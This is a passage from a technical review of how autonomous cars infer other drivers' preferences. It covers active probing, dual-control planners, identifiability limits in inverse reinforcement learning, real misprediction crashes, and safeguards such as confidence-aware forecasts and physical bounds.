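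Calculating acceleration this way magnifies sensor noise. At ten frames a second, independent speed errors of 0.1 m/s produce acceleration errors of about 1.4 m/s², more than half the 2.3 m/s² difference between the aggressive and timid drivers in the example. Comparing speeds one second apart reduces the error to 0.14 m/s². The ego car then gets only one update a second, but it loses little information because a follower's deviations last longer than a second.

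## How should a car act while it is still unsure what kind of driver it faces?

At the merge, the ego car has to act before it has inferred the preferences of the driver on the main road. Suppose pulling out ahead is worth +1 if the driver brakes, 0 if they hold speed and −5 if they accelerate, and staying on the ramp is worth 0. A considerate driver brakes with probability 0.665 and accelerates with probability 0.090, so pulling out is worth 0.665 − 5 × 0.090 = +0.215 on average, compared with −3.24 for a hurried driver.

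A planner can treat every driver as the average driver implied by the single fitted reward, who takes each action a third of the time. Alternatively, it can plan for the more likely type, or weight both types by their estimated probabilities. If both types start out equally likely, the three planners assign the following values to pulling out.

| | Average driver | Most likely driver | Whole belief |
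|---|---|---|---|
| After one brake | −1.33 | +0.215 | −0.20 |
| After two brakes | −1.33 | +0.215 | +0.15 |

The average-driver planner never pulls out, even if the driver brakes ten times. The most-likely planner pulls out after one brake, although about one in eight drivers who brake once is hurried. The whole-belief planner waits after one brake, because the loss from that one hurried driver would exceed the combined gain from the other seven. It pulls out when the probability that the driver is considerate passes 0.938, which takes a second brake.

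The −5 makes sense only if the ego car can still abort by braking hard. It can't stand for a crash, because even a considerate driver accelerates one time in eleven. If the penalty when the driver accelerates were larger than 7.4, pulling out would never be worthwhile, however sure the car was that the driver was considerate.

### What knowing the other drivers is worth

Sunberg and colleagues compared the same three approaches on a simulated motorway, where the ego car had to move from the rightmost of four lanes to the leftmost in traffic with up to ten other cars. The ego car earned a point for each time step in the target lane and lost λ points whenever any vehicle, including itself, braked harder than 4 m/s². Hard braking is the measure of danger because the simulation rules out collisions.

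Besides the Intelligent Driver Model, the other drivers followed a lane-changing rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". A MOBIL driver first checks that the car behind in the new lane wouldn't have to brake harder than a set limit, then changes lanes if

(ã_c − a_c) + p [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa

The symbol a is a car's acceleration without the lane change, and ã is its acceleration with it. The letters c, n and o refer to the driver who is deciding, the new follower and the old follower. The politeness p is the weight given to the followers, and the threshold Δa keeps drivers from changing lanes for a trivial gain.

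Suppose a lane change would let a driver accelerate by an extra 0.8 m/s² but force the new follower to brake at 0.9 m/s², with no effect on the old follower. An aggressive driver (p = 0, Δa = 0) counts only the 0.8 and changes lanes. A normal driver (p = 0.5, Δa = 0.1) gets 0.35 and also changes lanes. A timid driver (p = 1, Δa = 0.2) gets −0.1 and stays in the current lane.

All the planners used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. The average-driver planner used the normal parameters for every driver. The most-likely planner used the highest-weighted guess from a particle filter. The whole-belief planner drew a new guess for each simulated future. A fourth, omniscient planner was given every driver's true parameters, which no real car could have, to provide an approximate upper bound on performance.

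When drivers' parameters varied independently and each planner was allowed to cause an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the omniscient planner reached the lane in half the time the average-driver planner took, 9.0 seconds sooner. When both had to reach the lane in 10 seconds on average, the omniscient planner caused half as many hard brakes. The whole-belief planner closed about half of the gap between these two planners, and the most-likely planner closed very little of it. When a single aggressiveness number determined all the parameters, the whole-belief and most-likely planners both closed the gap completely.

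In that population, a driver who cruises at 36 m/s must be about three-quarters of the way from timid to aggressive, with a time gap of about 1.3 seconds and a politeness of about 0.26, so the whole belief is concentrated on the most likely driver. When the parameters are independent, the highest-weighted guess has a nearly arbitrary politeness, but the most-likely planner still plans as if that value were certain.

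Real drivers presumably fall between these extremes. At a correlation of 0.75, planning with an estimate of the driver's aggressiveness recovered most of the loss, even though the filter wrongly assumed a perfect correlation.

The whole-belief planner allowed for later observations, but it also ran 2,500 simulated futures per step, compared with 500 for the most-likely planner, which may have added to its lead. All the drivers also followed the formulas that the planners assumed, so the 9 seconds are the value of knowing a driver's parameters when the model is exactly right.

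### Nudging to find out

A driver cruising in a clear lane shows little except a preferred speed, however long the ego car watches. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) used active probing, in which the ego car acts to prompt an informative reaction, for instance by edging into a driver's lane to see how the driver responds.

Their planner measures uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ), where φ is the driver's hidden type. Entropy is highest when every type is equally likely and zero when the car is certain. Over a short horizon, the planner looks for the actions that maximise the expected value of

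H(belief now) − H(belief later) + λ × driving reward

The first two terms together measure the information gained. The weight λ, which Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment, sets how much ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions count relative to that information.

In the merge example, when the driver is equally likely to be considerate or hurried, the entropy is 0.69. If the ego car stays on the ramp and shows no sign of merging, observing the driver's next action lowers the entropy by 0.05 on average. If the ego car starts to pull out, the average drop is 0.25, because considerate and hurried drivers then tend to do opposite things.

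Sadigh and colleagues tried to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones. They used Levine and Koltun's method to learn a reward from people driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand to represent distraction. The model also assumes that every driver knows the ego car's planned actions in advance. Its distracted driver therefore knows what the ego car will do but cares less about crashing, whereas a real driver looking at a phone doesn't see the car. The two may behave alike when a car drifts towards them, but probably not once the real driver looks up.

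In simulation, the ego car nudged into a human driver's lane, braked in front of the driver, or inched into a junction. In each scenario, it identified the driver's state better than a car that only watched, which sometimes inferred the wrong state.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove the same scenes with a steering wheel and pedals, either paying attention or playing a game on a phone. Across all conditions, with the probing and passive cars pooled, the average estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing moved the estimate further in the right direction for both groups. The difference was statistically significant, but the paper shows its size only as curves. The reported F statistics are in the thousands. With only eight people, this suggests that the analysis counted many moments of the same drive as separate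 evidence.

An advantage of this study over most work on drivers' preferences is that the researchers knew what type of driver the car faced, because they had assigned it. However, they measured only how well the car identified drivers, not whether it then drove better. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, reports in its abstract that active information gathering also improved efficiency.

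Passive observation can mislead the car about what a driver wants. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), a simulated driver who wanted to drive at 25 m/s was stuck behind an autonomous car driving at 20 m/s. When the autonomous car only observed, it estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.9 m/s, because the driver never went faster than the car in front. When it alternated five seconds of observing with five seconds of probing, choosing the actions it expected to change its belief the most, its estimate was 23.6 m/s. However, the estimates took 50 seconds, far longer than a merge allows.

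### Plans that count what they will learn

Sadigh and colleagues reward the car directly for gaining information. A planner can instead estimate how useful information will be by including its own future belief updates in the plan. Control engineers call both approaches dual control, because the same action moves the car and helps it learn. Adding a separate reward for information is explicit dual control, and planning with future belief updates is implicit dual control.

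Suppose the driver at the merge has braked once. Pulling out is worth −0.20 and giving up is worth 0, so a planner that ignores future learning gives up. But the ego car could start to pull out while it still has room to drop back. The driver then brakes again with probability 0.597, in which case completing the merge is worth 0.153. After any other response, the ego car drops back, which is worth 0. Starting to pull out is therefore worth 0.597 × 0.153, or about 0.09.

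If the ego car only watches from the ramp, the driver has less reason to brake and does so with probability 0.17, so the value of the same option is 0.02. The probe is therefore worthwhile if it loses no more than 0.07 in time or comfort. An implicit planner makes this comparison itself, whereas an explicit planner may give up time or comfort for information that wouldn't change what it does.

A planner can use the whole belief and still not behave this way. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), built for real-time driving on ordinary processors, keeps a belief over other cars' future paths and chooses among nine manoeuvres (three routes, each with three small sideways shifts). It uses an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. In the example, that would value waiting at 0.881 × 0.215 = 0.19, as if the car were about to learn the driver's type without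 probing. Such a planner therefore has no reason to accept a lower immediate reward in order to probe.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* shows how implicit dual control works in practice. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is one way the other drivers might respond. It updates its belief about them along every branch and weights the branch by its probability. The objective has no term for gaining information, but the car still probes other drivers. In one simulated merge, it sped up 0.8 seconds into the encounter, saw the other driver yield, and merged ahead without braking. On a roundabout, it tested a driver who was blocking its exit, and went round again when that driver didn't yield.

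The tree grows quickly with more cars and lanes. On a three-lane motorway with up to five reacting drivers, a neural network predicted 76.3% of the yes-or-no choices with enough confidence to fix them in advance. Fixing them made planning 2.5 times faster on average. Most plans still took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, but the car needed a new one every 0.2 seconds.

### Probing only when it matters

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compared planners of increasing sophistication in 600 simulated ramp merges each. Half of the other drivers were cautious and half were aggressive. None of the planners had a collision, but they differed in how often the ego car merged ahead of the other car and how much computation they needed.

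| Planner | Merged ahead | Time to complete (s) | Computation per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for the worst case | 1.0% | 5.85 | 0.047 |
| Several futures, no reactions | 4.6% | 5.22 | 0.324 |
| Several futures, with reactions | 24.6% | 4.93 | 0.431 |
| Explicit dual control | 47.3% | 4.62 | 0.434 |
| Implicit dual control | 43.0% | 4.65 | 1.148 |
| Switching | 44.8% | 4.67 | 0.313 |

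With half the drivers unwilling to yield, about 50% may be close to the most that any planner could manage.

The increase from 24.6% to over 40% isn't all due to probing. As printed, the planner with reactions gives cautious and aggressive drivers equal weight throughout and never uses its belief, so the comparison lacks a car that learns passively. The explicit planner doesn't weight its futures by the belief either, and uses it only in the information term, which rewards the ego car for being close to the other car while it is unsure about the driver. Some of the explicit planner's success may therefore come from assertiveness rather than probing. It also accelerated and braked more than the implicit planner, with a control effort of 22.9 compared with 12.6.

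The switching planner reduces computation by choosing among simpler and more elaborate planners at each step. Qi and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 situations and labelled each with the simplest planner that did nearly as well as the best one. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from the two cars' states and the current belief, penalizing it more for choosing a planner that was too simple than one that was too elaborate. In the merging tests, the switching planner used implicit dual control in 1.4% of steps, planning with reactions in 42.3% and worst-case planning in 56.3%. It merged ahead as often as implicit dual control alone, with about a quarter of the computation.

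That is good evidence that probing matters only at a few moments. But the method is still too slow, because the simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and only the worst-case planner could plan that quickly on average.

### Merge and collision rates in 2026

Three planners from 2026 approach probing differently. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) models its belief about a driver at two levels: whether the driver intends to yield, and how, such as gently or abruptly. It rewards the ego car for reducing the entropy of both. The printed objective has the wrong sign and would reward more uncertainty, so anyone reimplementing the planner has to flip the sign.

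*When to Probe and When to Act* converts the variance of the car's belief about the driver into a score called clarity, equal to 1/(1 + variance). A variance of 0.05, for example, gives a clarity of 0.95. The planner penalizes low clarity, so the car gradually stops probing as it learns. Low clarity also widens the safety margin, which the planner applies to the average of the worst 5% of predicted outcomes (the conditional value at risk).

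Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) object in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that dual control usually relies on simple driver models that miss much of how people drive. They replace these models with a neural network trained on recorded traffic, which predicts how the surrounding cars would respond to each plan the ego car considers. A plan that makes other drivers' intentions clear gets a lower predicted collision risk, so the planner tends to prefer it.

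| Planner and task | Runs | Successful merges | Best alternative | Collisions | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarty and colleagues, lane merge | 500 | 96% | 92% | not given | not given |
| *When to Probe and When to Act*, lane merge | 500 | 94.6% | 92.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, adjacent lane | 20 | 75% | 62.5% | not given | not given |
| Mustafa and colleagues, on-ramp | 20 | not given | not given | 0% | 10% |

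The three planners can't be ranked by these rates, because each team simulated its own drivers. Some of the margins in *When to Probe and When to Act* are also small. The collision counts are six against seven, and the two-point lead in success could be due to chance. The closest rival, another dual-control planner, kept the settings from its original paper, while the researchers tuned the other three for the test. The lead over the 2018 method of Sadigh and colleagues is more convincing, since that method completed 86.6% of merges and collided in 3.0%.

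Another experiment in the same paper better separates the benefits of probing from those of allowing for uncertainty. A version of the planner that treated its mean estimate as the truth succeeded in 78.4% of runs and collided in 5.6%. Adding a fixed safety margin for uncertainty cut collisions to 0.5%, but the average run took 7.9 seconds instead of 5.0. The full planner, with probing and a margin that shrinks as uncertainty falls, took 5.6 seconds, succeeded in 92.9% of runs and collided in 0.9%. Allowing for uncertainty accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, and probing helped shorten the runs again.

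Mustafa and colleagues ran a less circular test, because their simulated drivers followed a car-following formula while the planner's predictions came from recorded traffic. One alternative planner used the same predictions but kept the probabilities of different responses fixed over the planning horizon, so the car had nothing to gain from probing. This version merged into the adjacent lane in 56.25% of runs and collided in 15% of on-ramp runs. The samples are very small. The merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, which doesn't fit the stated 20 runs, and if there were 16 runs, their planner's lead over the best alternative was two merges. A true collision rate above 10% could also produce 20 runs without a collision.

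Success rates above 90% come from encounters with one other car whose behaviour the researchers programmed. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark for complete driving systems, *DriveMind* (2026) completed 41.25% of merging tasks when it tracked several hypotheses at once and 31.25% when it didn't, so most merges failed either way. Tracking raised its success at giving way from 30% to 70%, but raised its success at obeying traffic signs only from 34% to 37%. That pattern makes sense if the benefit comes from anticipating other people.

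### Testing people who have not agreed to it

A car that probes other drivers learns about them by making them do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as brake or hesitate, and they haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. Probing can also be most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect. For example, braking in front of someone can reveal whether they are looking at the road because a person who isn't looking may fail to slow down, but that same failure could cause a crash.

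Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether drivers accept being probed, and that people might react badly. Probing might also make a defensive driver aggressive, which would change what it was supposed to measure. Their planner limits the danger. When the driver seemed distracted in the user study, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the junction.

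Chakravarty and colleagues go further and reject any probe whose worst predicted outcomes exceed a fixed limit, which they say keeps probes within human risk tolerance. But the designers chose that limit, and no drivers took part in the study. Their car also left smaller gaps on average (7.6 metres) than the alternatives (8.1 to 9.8 metres), and they report that it sometimes crashed in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room for a useful probe.

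*When to Probe and When to Act* proves that probing can add no more to the planned cost than a fixed weight times the remaining ambiguity (one minus clarity), plus any solver error. The guarantee assumes the driver's character stays constant and the car's uncertainty is well calibrated. But the cost covers only the ego car's speed, effort, progress and safety margin, so a probe that made the other driver brake sharply without reducing that margin would add little to it.

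Wang, Lyu and Dolan argue that a little disturbance early can prevent more later. In their second simulation, the ego car probed how much headway a driver wanted, then opened a gap so that the driver could leave a lane that was about to end. Compared with a car that had only watched, it reduced total accelerating and braking by 14% for that driver and by 38% for the surrounding traffic. The passive car did worse because it had inferred a headway of 109 metres, while the probing car had inferred 48. But the paper also gives an average headway of 42 metres at that speed on US Highway 101, and a car that assumed this average would have opened a similar gap without probing.

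The same paper shows how easily a car can go from probing a driver's preferences to controlling what the driver does. In the first simulation, after the ego car inferred that the driver behind wanted to go faster, it slowed down to block them until they moved to the inner lane. The driver ended up going about 20% faster, so the manoeuvre may well have been in their interest, but they had no say in it.

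Another reply is that human drivers probe each other all the time. Mustafa and colleagues give the example of inching forward during a merge to see whether anyone yields. This is a fair defence of small movements that other people recognise as a request, but it is much weaker for braking on an open motorway to test the driver behind, because few people would recognise that as a request.

Outside driving, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, weigh the comfort of the people around a robot against the information it gains, and tuned their robot to behave less aggressively. In their simulations, active probing reduced the error in estimating people's personalities by 29% and the robot's uncertainty by 80%. Confidence that grows so much faster than accuracy would be a problem on a road, because the car acts on it within seconds.

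A car's objective could also penalize the disturbance that probing causes. Sunberg and colleagues' planner loses points when any vehicle brakes hard, so it would probe only if the expected gain outweighed the braking it caused. None of the three 2026 planners in the table includes such a penalty in its stated objective.

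## When does the inference go wrong, and how can the car stay safe when it does?

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled into the path of a city bus. According to the report Google filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the car had moved to the right-hand side of its lane to make a turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It waited while a few cars went past, then edged back towards the middle of the lane. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and expected it to slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the car, travelling at under 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was doing about 15 mph. The report lists no injuries. Google later wrote that the software had also predicted that the bus would slow down or stop.

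A bus driver might keep going in such a situation because stopping is inconvenient, because they haven't noticed the ego car, or because they expect it to wait. An ego car that infers preferences can go wrong in each case, with different consequences.

### Different weights, same driving

A driver's choices reveal only the product of β and the weights θ, so some errors in the weights don't show in their behaviour. Doubling β and halving θ, for example, leaves every forecast unchanged. But forecasts can become far too confident if an engineer combines the weights from one system with the β of another. A car that fixes both β and its list of candidate weights in advance has a similar problem, because the weights can't shrink to compensate if β is too high.

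A car also cannot infer how much weight a driver gives a feature that is zero whatever the driver does. For example, Le Cleac'h and colleagues use a closeness penalty that is zero when the cars are far apart. The car's belief about such a weight should not change, but it can if the candidate drivers also differ in other weights.

Suppose the driver on the main road is still far from the ramp, so closeness is zero for every action. The hurried driver accelerates there with probability 0.79 and the considerate one with probability 0.51, because the hurried driver minds delay more. If the car counts ten accelerations as separate choices, it becomes 99% sure that the driver is hurried and expects the driver to brake at the merge with probability 0.10.

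Suppose the car also considers a third candidate, with weights (1.5, 1.5), who hates delay and closeness equally. Far from the ramp, this driver behaves the same way as the hurried one, so even a thousand accelerations there can't distinguish them. At the merge, the third driver brakes a third of the time. If all three candidates are equally likely at first, the forecast of braking after ten accelerations is 0.21, twice as high as before. With only two candidates, the car had learned nothing about closeness from the driver and had relied on how its designers paired the weights. That is reasonable if the pairing comes from recorded traffic, but not if they made it up.

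### A driver who has not seen the car

A considerate driver who hasn't noticed the ego car doesn't take its closeness into account. The driver brakes, holds speed and accelerates with probabilities 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, as on an empty road. If the ego car assumes the driver has seen it, it treats each acceleration as strong evidence that the driver is hurried. On average, each action adds 0.64 to the log odds of "hurried", so after five actions the ego car's probability for "hurried" is typically 0.96.

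For the next second or so this mistake does little harm, since both kinds of driver tend to keep going. It becomes dangerous if the ego car forces its way in. When the ego car pulls out sharply, even the hurried driver in the model brakes with probability 0.79, while the driver who hasn't seen the car brakes with probability 0.19. A planner that allows for hurried drivers but not inattentive ones will therefore overestimate the chance that an inattentive driver brakes.

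The obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis in which the driver's reward leaves out the ego car. The distracted driver that Sadigh and colleagues modelled doesn't work here, because that driver still knows what the ego car will do. Even with the right hypothesis, one acceleration is weak evidence, favouring "hurried" over "has not seen me" by only 1.3 to 1. The ego car could distinguish the two better by moving slightly towards the lane, provided it can still stop if the other driver doesn't react.

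### When every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Suppose the driver on the main road has switched on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. In 20 actions, the car holds its speed 16 times, brakes three times and accelerates once. Neither the considerate nor the hurried weights describe this behavior. But because the car brakes two more times than it accelerates, the odds of "considerate" rise from even to 55 to 1, a belief of 0.98.

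The car now expects this driver to brake with probability 0.65, although the driver has braked 15% of the time. More data in the same proportions makes the error worse. After 40 actions, the odds in favour of "considerate" are about 3,000 to 1, and a car that counts correlated frames as separate choices reaches those odds sooner. This happens because the belief moves towards whichever candidate makes the data most probable, even if the data are still very improbable under that candidate. A comparison with random driving reveals the problem, because choosing each action a third of the time makes the 20 observed actions about 65 times more probable than "considerate" does.

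Such misfits may well be common. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) found that an IRL driver model chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions. After the bus collision, Google in effect added a missing feature by changing its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than cars.

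Other mispredictions have since led to recalls in the United States. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo said the mismatch in orientation between the two trucks had led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. In May 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of them collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox said its software could mispredict the motion of a car that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. These cases show that misprediction can cause crashes, but not that reward inference does, because the companies didn't say what kind of driver model produced the wrong forecasts.

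### What mathematicians have proved

Three groups of formal results concern how much anyone can learn about a person's reward from behaviour. They make very different assumptions.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make almost no assumptions about how people choose. They call the link between a reward and behaviour a planner, and observe that for any reward and any behaviour there is a planner that connects them. A driver who lets the ego car in may want to help, or may want to obstruct it and consistently fail. The noisily rational formula has a simple version of this ambiguity, since reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

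Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, such as a driver who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or one who wants exactly whatever they happen to do. The reversed pair is about as short as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that any sensible account of human bias is longer than the absurd ones. To choose among the explanations, an observer has to assume something about how rational people are, as engineers do whenever they require β to be positive.

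*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the noisily rational rule is true and that the observer knows the noise level, the effect of every action, the exact probability of every choice, and the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Even then, more than one reward fits the same choices, because people choose an action partly for its immediate reward and partly for where it leads. A driver who moves away from the ramp lane early may dislike being near merging cars or may just foresee a delay.

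Let v(s) be the total reward that a driver expects from situation s onwards. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of v, exactly one reward produces both v and the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a, λ is the noise level (the inverse of β), γ is the discount rate, and T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The behaviour therefore leaves one number per situation undetermined. A model of two cars with 160,000 situations and three actions has 480,000 reward values to find, but the behaviour supplies only 320,000 independent numbers.

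Observing a driver act on the same reward in two sufficiently different settings removes the ambiguity, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The settings may differ in the discount rate or in what the driver's actions lead to, for example if a lane ends in one and continues in the other. The theorem assumes the reward is the same in both settings, which is doubtful if the driver was running late in only one of them. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A reward formula with only two or three features has far fewer unknowns, so a single setting may be enough to identify it, but only because the designers have ruled out every other reward.

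Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when the assumed rule of behaviour is wrong. They find that a model of perfectly optimal drivers tolerates no error. With the noisily rational model, the inferred reward still ranks all ways of driving correctly when β is wrong. This theorem assumes unlimited data and weights of any size, so it is compatible with the finding that overestimating β harms inference in practice. If the real driver follows some other rule, the inferred reward still identifies the best way to drive, as long as the driver chooses the best action most often and every other action occasionally. These guarantees no longer hold if the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are wrong.

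A small error of this kind can lead to a very different reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They had presumed in 2022 that the reward would be similar. In the 2024 paper, they use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the effects of actions can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two have almost nothing in common.

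Such an error could arise with a crowded bus. The driver can't brake hard without throwing standing passengers forward, so an ego car that assumes the bus can brake like an ordinary car could wrongly infer that the driver strongly dislikes delay.

These are worst cases over a very wide range of possible rewards, in a world with finitely many states and actions. They show that inference can fail badly for some driver, but not that it does for most. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

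### Which results matter for prediction

An ego car at a merge needs to know what the other driver will do, and can often manage without knowing what the driver wants. In that case, Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters little, because it assumes an observer who already predicts the person perfectly. The result would matter for a car designed to be courteous by adding its estimate of the other driver's reward to its own. If that estimate had the wrong sign, the car would favor actions that make the driver worse off.

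The ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe is harmless when the ego car merges much as the recorded cars did, because all the candidate rewards predict the same behaviour there. It matters when the ego car does something new, because reward weights that give the same forecast at one merge can give different forecasts when the gap is larger.

Much the same applies to Skalse and Abate's theorems. Very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour, so a small error can greatly change the inferred reward but barely change the forecast in situations where the behaviour is so similar. A wrong discount rate would make forecasts worse later, for instance when the car uses weights learned on an open road to predict how a driver will act where a lane ends.

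By contrast, if a human driver hasn't noticed the ego car or has a motive the reward model omits, the forecast goes wrong immediately, even in familiar traffic. More observations of the same features won't fix either problem, and both are more urgent for a merging car.

### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of the robot's confidence in its own model, not of the person's consistency. If a person does something the model makes unlikely, β falls and the forecasts spread out. Their robot is a small drone flying near people on foot, but the algorithm works with any noisily rational model:

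1. Keep a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. When the person acts, update the belief with Bayes' rule.
3. Move the belief slightly towards uniform, so that older observations count for less.
4. Forecast the person's next position under each β, continue step by step from there, and average the forecasts using the belief.
5. Reject any point on the robot's path where the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, which was 1% in the tests.
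6. Start again with the next observation.

Suppose the ego car at the merge assumes that the driver is considerate and gives β values of 0, 1 and 3 equal probability. It predicts braking with probability 0.65. If the driver accelerates, the probability of β = 0 rises from 0.33 to 0.78, and the predicted probability of braking drops to 0.41. A second acceleration lowers it to 0.36. The car still can't infer what the driver wants, but after two observations its forecast no longer depends much on the assumption that the driver is considerate.

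The predicted probability of braking can't fall below a third, because β = 0 means random choice. This car would therefore never learn to expect acceleration, even from a driver who always accelerated. A joint belief over β and θ avoids that limit, and Fisac and colleagues consider it practical for only a few types of driver, such as distracted, cautious and aggressive.

The test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated drone with either the inferred β or a fixed value of 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, the three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the drone with the inferred β stayed further from them and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't in the model, the distances were similar, but the drone with the inferred β was several seconds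 faster. The extra caution didn't increase travel time overall, because the forecasts widened only when the person did something unexpected. But the walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. A car on a ramp also can't hover until its forecasts narrow again, and it could miss its gap if the other driver moves oddly.

Surprisingly, the drone with β fixed at 0.05, which kept confidence in its model low throughout, came closer to people near the spill than the drone that inferred β. The 1% threshold may be part of the reason. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the probability of finding them in any particular 0.3-metre square is only 0.7%. The actual check used a somewhat larger square to allow for the drone's tracking error, but a vague enough forecast can still fall below the threshold almost everywhere. Similarly, when a car's forecast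 is spread over a long stretch of lane, the probability at each point may be too low to count as risky. Wider forecasts make the car more cautious only if the threshold accounts for that spread.

The check also treats the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on replanning to respond if the risk grows. That is reasonable for a slow drone, but less so for a car already halfway into a lane.

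Such forecasts used to be difficult to compute quickly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulation samples a goal and a value of β from the joint belief, then moves the person step by step towards the goal with the degree of consistency set by β. The method produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and a real robot used it to move among several people. The model again covers people on foot and has no term for their reactions to the robot, so the results don't show whether the approach is fast enough for drivers who respond to the ego car.

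### A hypothesis for everything else

A simpler safeguard is to keep one broad hypothesis alongside the specific ones. In the cruise-control example, suppose the ego car starts with 45% on "considerate", 45% on "hurried" and 10% on a driver who chooses at random. After the same 20 actions, the probability of the random driver rises to 93%, and the forecast probability of braking is 35% instead of 65%.

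With the earlier values for pulling out (+1 if the driver brakes, 0 if they hold speed, −5 if they accelerate), the car without a fallback values the manoeuvre at +0.15 and goes, while the car with the fallback values it at −1.24 and stays on the ramp. Given how often this driver actually brakes and accelerates, the true value is −0.10, so staying is correct, but the fallback makes the merge look much worse than it is. A broad hypothesis based on what all recorded drivers did would probably be a better fallback than random choice, because it wouldn't treat braking and holding speed as equally likely.

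The fallback can delay the car even when the ordinary hypotheses describe the other driver well. If a considerate driver brakes twice, a car with a 10% fallback pulls out, just as it would with no fallback, but a car with a 30% fallback waits for the driver to brake a third time. At 25 m/s, each second of waiting uses up 25 metres of ramp.

### Limits on what the other car can do

Both of these safeguards still depend on probabilities. So do the ellipses that Le Cleac'h and colleagues draw around other cars, which shrink as the belief narrows, even if it narrows around the wrong estimate. Fisac and colleagues use worst-case limits, but only for how far the drone may stray from its own planned path, so their safety guarantee is only as good as their model of the person.

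Physical limits bound where another car can go, whatever its driver's motives. If a car on the main road is travelling at 25 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second, 22 after two and 50 after three. An ego car merging in front needs to consider only the forward end of this range. Over a four-second lane change, it has to allow 24 metres more than if the other car held its speed, which is about one extra second of headway.

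Gaps that large are rare in traffic where merging is hard. In the simulations by Qi and colleagues, the planner that prepared for the worst case almost never merged ahead of the other car. The less cautious planners had no collisions either, so the simulations don't show how many collisions the extra caution would have prevented with a worse driver model.

A strict bound would forbid every merge, because a driver could always hit the ego car from behind once it is in the lane. Designers have to assume at least that a driver with a clear view and enough warning will brake moderately, which is still an assumption about behaviour, but a much weaker one than a complete reward function.

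A far milder rule would have been enough for the Google car. A bus that keeps going at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds. If the car had waited behind the sandbags until that stretch of the lane was clear, it would have lost a few seconds.

The ego car can be less cautious if it applies the worst-case bound only to its escape route instead of the whole merge. It begins to pull out based on its belief about the other driver, provided it could still return to the ramp if that driver did the worst thing physically possible. This works only while there is ramp left, and Schwarting and colleagues found that the best evidence about the other driver tends to come when most of the ramp is gone.

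## Do reward-based models match real drivers better than other predictors?

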